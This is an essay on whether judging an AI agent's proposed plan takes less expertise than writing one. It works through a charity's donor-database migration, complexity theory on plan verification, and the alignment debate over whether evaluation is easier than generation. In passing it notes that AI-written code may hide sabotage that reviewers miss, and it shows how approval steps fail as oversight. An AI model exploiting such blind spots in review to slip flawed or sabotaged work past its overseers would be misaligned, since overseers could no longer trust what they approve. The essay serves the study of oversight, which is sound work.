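# Whether judging a proposed task decomposition is easier than producing one

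## What judging a plan involves

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a database. Either the person who wants the work done writes out the steps, or the agent proposes a breakdown and the person decides whether to accept it. People disagree about whether judging a breakdown takes less expertise than writing one. The answer affects who can sensibly hand work to an agent and how much protection an approval step gives.

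The *principal* is the person who wants the work done and is responsible for accepting or rejecting the plan. The *agent* is the AI system that proposes the plan and carries it out. A *decomposition* is a set of subtasks that together should achieve a goal. A *plan* is a decomposition with its steps in order, which is the form agents usually present. *Domain knowledge* covers both the subject and the local situation, such as how databases work in general and how a particular office has used its own database over the years.

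### The specification burden and the reply to it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes "atomic execution", where an agent follows strict specifications for a narrowly scoped task, from open-ended delegation, where the agent has authority to break an objective down and pursue sub-goals. Narrow tasks appeal to people who worry about what an agent might do unasked, but someone must first divide the goal into pieces small enough to specify and then write the specifications. The *specification burden* is the time and expertise a principal spends turning a goal into instructions precise enough to delegate.

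Chai and Railton (2026) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a user may find it "difficult or impossible" to lay down every plan and sub-goal in advance, especially under uncertainty. Their example is a driverless taxi, which would be little use to the public if riders had to specify every action on the way to their destination. The difficulty also varies between users. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning feature for Microsoft Excel, and they note in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* that spreadsheet users may lack the skill of dividing problems into subproblems, which professional programmers practise daily.

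The principal can instead state a goal and let the agent propose a decomposition, which the principal accepts, rejects or asks the agent to change. Each piece can still be narrow, but the principal no longer has to invent the pieces. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described an early version in which generative models propose diverse plans, critics help to select among them, and separate agents carry out bounded tasks. Many coding tools now have a *plan mode*, in which the agent shows its plan for approval before it acts. The argument for this approach relies on the *generation–verification asymmetry*, the claim that checking a proposed answer is easier than producing one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this holds for many tasks, including alignment research.

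Letting an agent propose the plan may spare the user from working out the steps, but the user still has to specify the task. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less well when constraints were unclear and seldom asked about them. It advises users to state the constraints before delegating, including which data sources the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. It then advises them to say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change and, if cost matters, when the agent should stop searching. An agent needs this information however well it decomposes tasks. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) divides the work similarly. Agents can draft specifications, look for ambiguities and suggest tests, but an authorised human must still commit to what the specification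 means.

The objection is that judging the steps takes the same knowledge as working them out. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that this is true of some checks but not others. Some checks are bounded, so a student who could not have solved a differential equation can still substitute a proposed solution back in and see whether it fits. But to decide whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process, a student needs roughly the competence to have built the model, and often more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". Osano adds that people are most tempted to use AI on exactly the tasks that lack a bounded check. The argument is about students and has supporting studies, but the paper does not measure it on principals reading plans. The distinction still applies to plans, where the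 question becomes which checks are bounded.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean that judging takes less time, computation or knowledge, or that it leads to fewer errors.

Judging a plan nearly always takes less time than producing one. A page that took an afternoon to write takes five minutes to read. But this is weak evidence that judging is easier, because a principal who understands nothing on the page can read it just as fast.

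Computation means the number of elementary operations a procedure needs, given an exact rule for what counts as a correct answer. Finding an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once may require a very long search, while checking a finished timetable takes one pass through the student lists. Complexity theorists have proved results about such gaps and about where they disappear, but the proofs assume that somebody has already written the rule down. In the conceptual paper *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) distinguish closed tasks from open ones on this basis. In a closed task, the checker largely exists beforehand, with the legal moves, success criteria and admissible evidence all settled. In an open task, somebody has to find or assemble parts of the checker during the work. Their example is a request to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. Judging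 whether an itinerary is correct requires knowing the new meeting time, the current travel policy, the fare difference allowed without approval, and who can approve a larger one. Most plans that people give to agents are open in this sense.

The dispute over the specification burden is mainly about which facts and skills a person needs to judge a plan, and whether they are fewer than the person would need to write one. A principal who judges a plan instead of writing it may save a great deal of time but still need exactly the same knowledge.

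Errors are the hardest of the four to measure. Judging seems easier in this sense if a person's verdicts are wrong less often than the person's own plans, but the accuracy of those verdicts can depend on how many of the judged plans are sound. If four in five of an agent's plans are sound, a principal who approves everything unread is right 80% of the time and catches no flaws. If beginners write sound plans, say, 40% of the time, that 80% reflects the agent's skill and isn't evidence that beginners judge better than they plan. A useful measure has to count the share of flawed plans that the judge catches and, separately, the share of sound plans that the judge wrongly rejects.

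### Six checks on one plan

An invented case shows what the judge is up against. A charity wants to move its donor records from an old database to a new one in time for its autumn appeal. The director, who has never administered a database, gives the job to an agent. The agent proposes the following plan:

1. Export the tables of donors and gifts from the old database to files.
2. Merge duplicates, treating two donor records with the same surname and postcode as one person.
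3. Import the files into the new database, using the donor number to attach each gift to its donor.
4. Delete the records in the old database.
5. Check that the new database holds the right number of donors.
6. Send the autumn appeal to every donor in the new database.

This plan reads well, but it fails all six checks that a plan has to pass: the order of the steps, the correctness of each step, the fit between steps, feasibility, the truth of the premises and coverage of the goal.

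The *order* is wrong, since step 4 destroys the originals before the copies are checked in step 5. Any attentive reader can see this without knowing the charity or databases. It takes only the common-sense rule that you keep the original until the copy has proved good, and everything needed to apply that rule is on the page. Some faults of sequence are harder to spot. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may permit steps individually but forbid them in combination. For example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both in the same workflow. A reader who doesn't know the rule will see two permitted steps and pass them.

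*Correctness of each step* means that each step does what it is meant to do. Step 2 is incorrect because it merges a father and daughter who live at the same address. The director has a fair chance of catching this error, which takes knowledge of households but hardly any of software. The director could not do the same check on a step written in a database query language.

*Fit between steps* means that each step produces what the next one needs. Suppose the old database exports dates as day/month and the new one reads them as month/day. A gift made on 3 April is then recorded as a gift made on 4 March. A reader who examines the export and the import separately will find both correct. Step 5 misses the error too, because it counts donors and the count is right. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 silently become a different valid date. The 221 that fall after the twelfth of a month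 are invalid as month/day, so the import may produce an error that somebody notices. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that people direct through AI agents in plain language, describes the same kind of flaw. One agent gathers papers under one definition of the topic, a second analyses them under a slightly different definition, and the result looks coherent although its premise is muddled. Neither agent can detect the mismatch alone, and neither can a judge who knows only one side of the handover.

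*Feasibility* is whether the charity can carry out the steps with the permissions, tools and time it has. Only the old database's supplier can export whole tables, and it takes three weeks to answer. Nothing in the plan shows this problem. Real plans fail in this way too. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about plans written by coding agents. One described a plan that depended on a connection that was impossible because of a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

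*Truth of the premises* is a separate matter, since a feasible plan can rest on a false belief. Step 3 relies on each donor number belonging to one donor. But the charity once absorbed a smaller one and kept both sets of numbers, so a few hundred numbers now belong to two people each. The import runs without errors but credits some gifts to the wrong people. Felder and colleagues found that practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, rather than whether its proposal would work, and concluded that a polished plan can hide uncertainty about its premises. An unstated premise is even harder to question, because the judge must first notice it.

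The last thing to judge is *coverage of the goal*. The old database keeps people who refused mailings in a separate table. No step mentions that table, so it stays behind, step 4 may well erase it, and step 6 sends the appeal to everyone who asked the charity not to write. This is an *error of omission*, meaning that the plan lacks a needed step or condition. The bad merging rule in step 2 is an *error of commission*, a flaw in something the plan does contain. The director may know that some donors refused mailings, but doesn't know that the old system stores the refusals apart from the donors, so the phrase "tables of donors and gifts" sounds complete. Whoever administered the old system would see the gap at once.

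In Osano's terms, the check on order is bounded here, and the check on step 2 is very nearly so. For the date formats, the supplier, the donor numbers and the missing table, the judge needs facts that aren't in the plan, so the objection is right about those four. That doesn't mean the director should write the plan. Someone who can't see that the table is missing from the agent's plan would most likely have left it out of their own, and the agent might find it if it can inspect the old database.

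### When it pays to let the agent write the plan

A rough calculation makes the comparison explicit. Let W be the time the principal needs to write a plan and R the time needed to review one. Let p be the chance that the agent's plan is flawed and q the chance that the principal's own plan would be. Let d be the share of flawed plans that the review catches, and L the loss, in hours of work, when a flawed plan goes ahead. Judging the agent's plan then costs less than writing one whenever

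R + p(1 − d)L < W + qL.

The left side is the time spent reading plus the expected loss from flaws the reader misses. The right side is the time spent writing plus the expected loss from the principal's own mistakes. These values are illustrative and don't come from any study: W is 4 hours, R is half an hour, p is 0.2 and L is 40 hours.

| Principal | Cost of writing the plan | Cost of judging the agent's plan |
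| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert (q = 0.1, d = 0.5) | 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 hours | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4.5 hours |
| Novice (q = 0.6, d = 0) | 4 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 hours | 0.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.5 hours |

The novice catches nothing and still saves 19.5 hours by judging the plan instead of writing one, far more than the expert's 3.5. The review doesn't contribute to this saving, since the total would have been 8 hours instead of 8.5 if the novice had approved the plan unread. All the benefit comes from the agent planning better than the novice, and it disappears if the agent is poor at the job. With p at 0.7, judging takes the novice 28.5 hours, slightly more than writing.

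The expert's position is different. Solving the inequality for d gives

d > 1 − q/p − (W − R)/(pL).

With a loss of 40 hours, the expert needs to catch only a little over 6% of flawed plans for delegating to be better than writing the plan. With a loss of 400 hours, the figure is about 46%, and it approaches 50% as the loss grows. An expert who plans better than the agent therefore depends more on the review as the loss increases. For the novice, the right-hand side is negative at any size of loss, so delegating is better than writing even if the review catches no flaws. The objection is that d falls as q rises, meaning that the people who would write bad plans are also the people who miss flaws. Even if that is true, delegating can still be the right choice for the novice.

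The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally harmful and that repairing a caught flaw takes the principal no time, and it leaves out sound plans that an overcautious judge rejects. It also compares only two options, judging a plan and writing one. When the loss from a flaw is 400 hours, the novice can expect to use or lose 80.5 hours by judging and 244 by writing, and it is probably more sensible to pay somebody who knows the old database. At the other extreme, Tomašev and colleagues describe a floor below which the overhead of delegating, including verification, exceeds the value of the task, so doing it directly is more efficient. In the inequality, this is the case where writing a plan takes barely longer than reading one and mistakes do little harm.

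The closest published model is in Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which adds up the human effort spent on specifying, verifying, correcting and decomposing. Handing the decomposition to the agent reduces the effort spent on decomposing and makes the total depend more on verification. Liang concludes that total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as some fixed share of decisions needs human input, and that better agents lower the rate but keep the growth proportional. The model cannot settle whether judging is easier, because it takes the relative effort of specifying and verifying as an input. In the main simulations, specifying a novel decision takes 1 unit of effort and verifying any decision takes 0.05 or less. Each error that the agent fails to correct itself adds repair effort, as though the human found every one, so the model has no counterpart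 to d, which is the subject of the objection.

There is reason to think d is often low. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who reviewed a computer-using agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. These reviewers were reading a record of past actions rather than a plan, but spotting a bad assumption in a fluent list of steps is similar work in both cases.

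People may still delegate when d is low. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and scarce expertise. This gap makes it rational for a firm to deploy unverified work, while others bear part of the risk. The charity's calculation also leaves out the risk to others, since L counts the hours the charity loses but not the effect on people who receive a letter they had refused. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents are valuable partly because they need less human specification, but that the same freedom raises the risk of consequential actions nobody foresaw.

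Whether the director should let the agent write the plan is therefore a separate question from whether the director's approval controls what happens, and each needs its own evidence. Hours saved and tasks completed help show whether letting the agent plan is useful. Approval gives the director control only if the director would have stopped the plan had it been flawed, and the novice in the table never would have.

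## When checking a plan takes less computation than finding one

Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, has exact results about finding and checking plans. Some support the generation–verification asymmetry, but in other settings checking a plan is as hard as finding one.

### P, NP and the case for a gap

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow introduces the subject by imagining a Meta employee who is asked to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But checking a given list of 300 names only means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer a moment.

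The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*.

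Researchers generally believe that the two classes differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons. Many people have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP, called *NP-complete*, and found none. And a fast algorithm for one of these would make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly, which seems too good to be true.

Neither reason is a proof, and in October 2026 the first began to look weaker. Since 1999 many theorists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and the hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)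 that OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. The new algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer can store. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved a related algebraic conjecture.

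Even a proof that P and NP differ would only describe the hardest inputs and how the computation they require grows as inputs get larger. Fortnow points out that software could still work well on the problems people care about. So the theory cannot show that a particular agent has done something hard when working on a particular plan.

### Checking a plan by simulating it

Classical planning is the simplest formal version of the task. A *state* is a list of which conditions are true. Each *action* has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which make conditions true or false. The *domain model* formally states every action's preconditions and effects. A plan solves the problem if its actions lead from the starting state to a state in which the goal conditions are true.

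A small model of the charity's database migration needs four conditions and four actions:

| Action | Requires | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | The old database holds the records | An export file exists |
| Import | An export file exists | The new database holds the records |
| Delete | The old database holds the records | The old database no longer holds them |
| Compare | Both databases hold the records | The copy is confirmed |

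At the start, the old database holds the records and the other three conditions are false. The goal is for the new database to hold the records, the copy to be confirmed and the old database to be empty. The agent proposed to export, import, delete and then compare. The first three actions succeed because their preconditions are true when they run. The fourth fails because the old database is already empty, so there is nothing to compare with. If the agent swaps the last two actions, all four succeed and the goal is met.

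*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) describes validating a classical plan as checking that the actions are applicable in the given order and that they reach a goal state, which takes polynomial time. Finding a plan can take much longer. With 10 possible actions and 12 steps there are 10^12 sequences, and a computer that tries a million a second needs more than eleven days to try them all. A thirteenth step raises that to nearly four months but adds only one step to the check.

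Good planning programs don't try every sequence, because many sequences lead to the same state. The charity's four conditions allow only 16 states, but 40 conditions would allow about a trillion, so finding a plan becomes hard again as the model grows.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and most theorists assume that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. The result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. To prove that polynomial memory is enough, Bylander used repeated halving. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every state as the halfway point and does the same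 for each half. A plan of a million steps needs only about 20 levels of halving, so the program stores few states at once, but trying every possible halfway state may take an enormous amount of time.

Planning can be harder than NP because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Suppose 30 conditions work like the digits of a binary counter, and the only available action is to add one. Getting from all zeros to all ones takes 1,073,741,823 steps. Checking a plan still takes time polynomial in its length, but this plan is far longer than the description of the problem.

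A principal won't approve a plan with a billion steps, so we can limit the problem to plans short enough to read. Finding one is then an NP problem, because a proposed plan can be checked quickly. It can still be hard, though. Bylander showed that planning is NP-complete when actions can only make conditions true, which keeps the shortest plan short. The planner has to choose which conditions to make true, because making one true can block an action that needs it to be false. For example, sealing a box prevents anyone from putting more in it. Finding a plan is easy in other cases, such as when actions have no preconditions. Bylander's planner then runs in polynomial time, which leaves little gap between the computation needed to find a plan and to check one.

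### Where checking is hard too

*Hierarchical task networks* represent rules about how people may break a task down, as well as what the result must be. Their *methods* replace compound tasks with smaller ones until only actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of a person who has to leave the house before travelling any distance, and can leave by the stairs or the lift. A valid plan must be executable, and the permitted methods must be able to produce it.

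Behnke and colleagues proved that checking whether a task hierarchy can produce a given plan is NP-complete. It remains so when the actions come in a known, executable order, and even when they have no preconditions or effects. The hard part is working out which step belongs to which task. To illustrate their proof, suppose a building has five junctions and six corridors, and we want to know whether guards at three junctions can watch every corridor from one end or the other. The plan to check consists of 30 visits, six to each junction. Two tasks in the hierarchy each stand for an unguarded junction and use all six visits to it. Another six tasks stand for the corridors, and each uses one visit to the junction at one of its corridor's ends. Twelve filler tasks each use one visit to any junction. The corridor tasks can therefore use only visits to the three remaining junctions, so anyone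 who assigns all 30 visits to tasks has also placed the guards, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large buildings.

The check becomes easy if every method puts its subtasks in a strict order, or if an agent reports which method it used for each task and which step came from which subtask. The list of methods alone is not enough, because steps with the same name may fit the tasks in many ways. Finding a plan is harder still in this setting, because no procedure can determine in every case whether one exists.

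Unknown facts about the starting state cause a different difficulty. Each independent yes-or-no fact that the principal doesn't know doubles the number of possible starting states, so 20 such facts give 1,048,576 states. The checker can ignore most of these if every action has the same effects everywhere. But the charity's import gives right or wrong dates depending on the format that the old database uses. When effects depend on the state, checking that a plan works from every possible start is *co-NP-complete*. If the answer to a co-NP problem is "no", there is a short proof of it, here a single starting state from which the plan fails. The check is hard because a plan can be written to evaluate a logical formula over the unknown facts, so a fast check would also quickly decide whether the formula is true for every combination of those facts.

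Chance adds cases as well. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time behind a moat and a quarter of the time without one. If the plan is to dig twice and then build, there is a moat with probability 3/4, and the plan succeeds with probability

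3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

This is quick because the example has only four states. The number of states to track grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given plan's chance of success exceeds some threshold is then PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that can be solved by determining whether more than half of all cases come out "yes". Finding a plan of limited size that passes the threshold is NP^PP-complete, which roughly means searching through candidate plans and doing such a count for each one. Finding a plan is therefore probably still harder than checking one, but checking is no longer quick.

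Estimating the chance of success takes much less work than calculating it exactly. A computer can simulate 10,000 runs of a plan and usually get within about one percentage point of the true success rate. That is accurate enough for ordinary comparisons between plans, but a disaster that happens once in a million runs will most likely not appear in the sample.

In some settings, checking a plan is no easier than finding one. A plan may leave the order of some steps open, and a cautious judge will accept it only if every permitted order has a good enough chance of success. Littman and colleagues found that checking such a plan is co-NP-complete, even when the model lists every state individually, while finding one is NP-complete. The planner can avoid considering every order by settling on one, but the judge has to evaluate whatever plan it receives.

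| Setting | Finding a plan | Checking a given plan | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known start, certain effects, fixed order | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial in the plan's length | Bylander; Behnke and colleagues |
| Task hierarchy | No procedure settles every case | NP-complete | Behnke and colleagues |
| Chance outcomes, fixed order, many conditions | NP^PP-complete | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
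| Chance outcomes, every permitted order must succeed, states listed one by one | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Plans with loops, many conditions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |

Agents often write plans with tests and loops, such as "if the import fails, fix the file and try again". The next step in such a plan depends on what the person or program carrying it out knows at the time. Behnke and colleagues cite a result by Lang and Zanuttini that checking these plans is EXPSPACE-complete in general, which is provably harder than finding a classical plan.

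Most of these results follow from the difference between showing that some plan works and showing that a particular plan works in every case. A search can stop at the first working plan it finds, but a checker has to rule out failure in every case. In classical planning, there is one starting state and each action has one outcome, so the checker only needs to simulate the plan once. Showing that a plan fails is easier because it takes only one bad case, which anyone can simulate.

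### Whether the subtasks add up to the goal

Simulation requires a plan detailed enough to run. A principal often sees only a list of subtasks, each with a promised result, and the question is whether those results would amount to the goal. Call a subtask's *guarantee* the statement that will be true once the subtask is complete. A decomposition is *sound* if the guarantees jointly imply the goal. With background facts B, guarantees G₁ to Gₖ and goal G, the condition is

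B ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₖ ⇒ G.

This condition means that the goal holds in every possible situation where the background facts and all the guarantees hold. The guarantees must all hold together at the end, so a subtask that undoes the result of an earlier one violates the condition.

The charity wants its appeal to reach every donor who hasn't refused mailings, and nobody who has. Suppose the subtasks guarantee that every donor is in the new database, that every gift belongs to the right donor, and that the appeal goes to everyone in the new database. A donor who refused mailings is a counterexample, because all three guarantees hold and the donor still gets the appeal. When a plan has an error of omission like this one, its guarantees can all be true without implying the goal.

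How much computation it takes to test the implication depends on the language in which the guarantees are written. If they are all rules of the form "if these conditions hold, so does that one", the test takes time roughly proportional to their total length. If they are arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not", the test is co-NP-complete, and with 30 yes-or-no facts there are about a billion situations to rule out in the worst case. If they can also use "every" and "some" over an unlimited range of things, a computer can eventually confirm any implication that holds, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes planning systems that allow a related test. The modeler can give a compound task its own preconditions and effects, and formal criteria then determine whether a method's steps implement the task's intended meaning.

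All of this assumes that each subtask delivers its guarantee, which somebody also has to check. When the subtask is to write a program, no general method can check this perfectly. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves that a checker for statements about what a program computes can approve every true statement and no false one only if the statements are trivial, meaning that each holds for all programs or for none. For nontrivial statements, a checker that never approves a false one must sometimes answer "don't know".

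Cousot and colleagues also compared checking a statement about a program with finding one. If there are infinitely many possible statements, finding is strictly harder. If there are finitely many, the two are equivalent in terms of what a computer can do in principle, because it can run the checker on every statement in turn. Similarly, anyone who can reliably check each option on a short list can also find the right one.

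### The knowledge in the domain model

After the agent swaps the last two steps, the charity's plan passes validation, but carrying it out would still lose the list of people who refused mailings. The four-condition model doesn't include that list, so the validator can't check for it. A planning program with the same model would have produced the same plan, and the validator would have approved it. If somebody adds "the new database holds the refusals" to the goal, the plan fails validation because no action makes that condition true. Detecting the fault takes almost no computation once the model contains the missing fact.

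The theorems don't settle the dispute over the specification burden, because they measure only the work that remains after somebody has supplied the domain model. Bylander's result and the polynomial check both assume full knowledge of the starting state and of every action.

A checker needs slightly less of the model than a planner, because it uses only the entries for the actions in the plan. If the old database offered ten ways of getting records out and the plan used one, the director would only have to understand that one. This saves some work, but the charity's worst problems lie in the entries that the checker does use. The table of actions omits that export requires the supplier's cooperation and that import changes some of the dates. A validator would catch the wrong order in any plan, but it can judge feasibility and premises only as well as its model describes them. Somebody has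 to write that model, and for a job that happens once, this may take longer than writing the plan, which is one difficulty for researchers who pair language models with plan validators.

Mathematics comes closer to a check that reduces the knowledge a judge needs. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Finding a formal proof of limited length is an NP problem. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

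In November 2026, shortly after proving the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Anthropic released a proof of the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI released another the same day. Both came with Lean versions, and Aaronson writes that these certify the proofs to a higher standard than a journal would normally demand. Checking such a proof by computer requires no insight into why the argument works.

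People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top of such a proof means what they intended. *ai solves 50 year old maths problem* (adambspencer, July 2026) describes this as a change from checking every step to checking "the fine print". Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The statement Lean had verified was a correct version of the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's, and Szeider could establish that without judging the proof.

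Reading a theorem's statement carefully takes much less expertise than finding the proof, because the statement is usually short and mathematicians largely agree on the definitions in it. The charity's director has no such statement to read, only the director's own wording, "Move the donor records in time for the appeal", which leaves out the refusals.

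## The dispute over whether evaluation is easier than generation

Most jobs that people give to agents come without a formal statement of success. Whether judging is still easier than producing in such cases has long divided alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. The stakes for them are high. AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI begins to improve itself, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The researchers usually call judging "evaluation" or "verification" and producing "generation". The argument for handing over the work runs as follows:

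1. In most fields, evaluating work is easier than generating it.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. So AI systems can generate alignment research while people keep control by evaluating it.

With "plans" in place of "alignment research", this is the argument for plan mode.

### Leike's examples

Jan Leike defends both premises in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's research strategy. Leike starts with NP problems, but most of the examples come from ordinary life. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and few could play as well as the players. People can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. Leike infers that the assessments must carry some information, since otherwise firms that skipped them would do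 better.

For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which compared separate committees' decisions on the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, disagreeing on 23% of all papers means that each committee rejects 46% of the papers the other accepts. Leike reports much higher agreement, 94%, on accepting the highest-rated papers.

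The NeurIPS figures also concern time. Reviewers are mostly researchers who write such papers themselves, so their agreement doesn't show that judging takes less knowledge. Football crowds do know less than the players, and phone buyers less than the manufacturer, but they can look at the scoreboard or try the phone. A principal who approves a plan has to decide before anything has happened. Leike leaves a similar question open, whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator can't run it. When the worry is sabotage, Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the hidden flaw.

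Leike lists other exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Nutritional supplements are another exception, because a buyer without a laboratory can't tell what is in the pill, and many poor products are sold. The charity's director is closer to the supplement buyer than to the phone buyer, since reading the plan doesn't show that the table of refusals is missing.

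Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. Critics reply that people are more likely to be convinced too easily by informal arguments, including ones with hidden flaws. That seems the more realistic danger for a principal reading a fluent plan.

### Problems selected for being easy to check

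The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general claim. Every problem in NP has solutions that are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports only the conclusion that, *among problems that are easy to check*, checking is easier than solving.

Wentworth's counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and ends is enough, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

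Wentworth makes a more practical argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using household items including a keyboard, a desk, a chair and a refrigerator. A buyer can easily check that a chair holds their weight and feels comfortable. Months later, the buyer may have a sore neck because the chair, desk and screen force it into a bad angle, and may not work out why. The buyer checked only the properties that came to mind. Wentworth argues that much of expertise is knowing which other properties to check, so an outsider can't easily verify it.

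The same distinction complicates a favourite example on the other side. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while checking that it works properly is quick. Visitors can see whether photos load, but most wouldn't think to ask whether the site stores passwords safely, just as the charity's director doesn't think to ask about the refusals.

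Another of Wentworth's examples applies directly to decompositions. A hundred workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part is right. The launch fails, and the worker who made one connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether it caused the failure. If each part independently has a 99% chance of being right, the product works only 37% of the time. A principal who judges subtasks one at a time can therefore be right about nearly all of them and still approve a plan that fails. The principal may not be able to tell from the failure which judgement was wrong, which makes it hard to get better at judging.

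### Sending back whatever is hard to check

One reply to the halting example is that a judge doesn't have to accept every program. Suppose you ask someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. They can build one of twelve inches, and you can see at a glance that it is tall enough. If they build one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" for sand to check it, but you could just ask them to make it taller. Likewise, a judge who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does, such as a program without loops or recursive calls.

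The judge can also ask for evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author supplies the factors, a computer can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime.

This strategy helps a lot with decompositions. The director could ask the agent to list every table in the old database and state what will happen to each, to import fifty donors first and show the old and new records side by side, and to keep the old database until after the appeal. A table called "mailing refusals" would now appear in the list, and the director would recognise its importance without having known that it existed. The director has to think of asking for the list, but "account for everything in the source" is a general request that would suit many jobs and takes much less knowledge than writing the migration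 plan.

A principal who approves only checkable plans gives up sound plans that rest on an expert's unexplained judgement. Checking can also cause delay. In the charity's case, the trial import takes time, and the appeal may go out late. Many websites similarly don't let users enter HTML, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler notation instead, which rules out many harmless designs along with the dangerous ones. Leike accepts this sort of loss in alignment research. If a model writes code that relies on an "intuition" that some number is prime and can't justify that intuition, he thinks the reviewers should throw the code out, even though it may be correct and the replacement slower.

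A more serious limit is that judges send back only what they find doubtful. A plan that the principal can't follow does little harm, because the principal can refuse it. The dangerous plan is one that the principal follows, believes and is wrong about. The effect depends on how good the agent is at the job, as these invented figures show:

| Of every 100 plans the agent proposes | Routine job | Hard job |
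| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 80 | 10 |
| Flawed, and the principal notices | 15 | 85 |
| Flawed, and the principal doesn't notice | 5 | 5 |
| Share of approved plans that are flawed | 5 of 85, or 6% | 5 of 15, or 33% |

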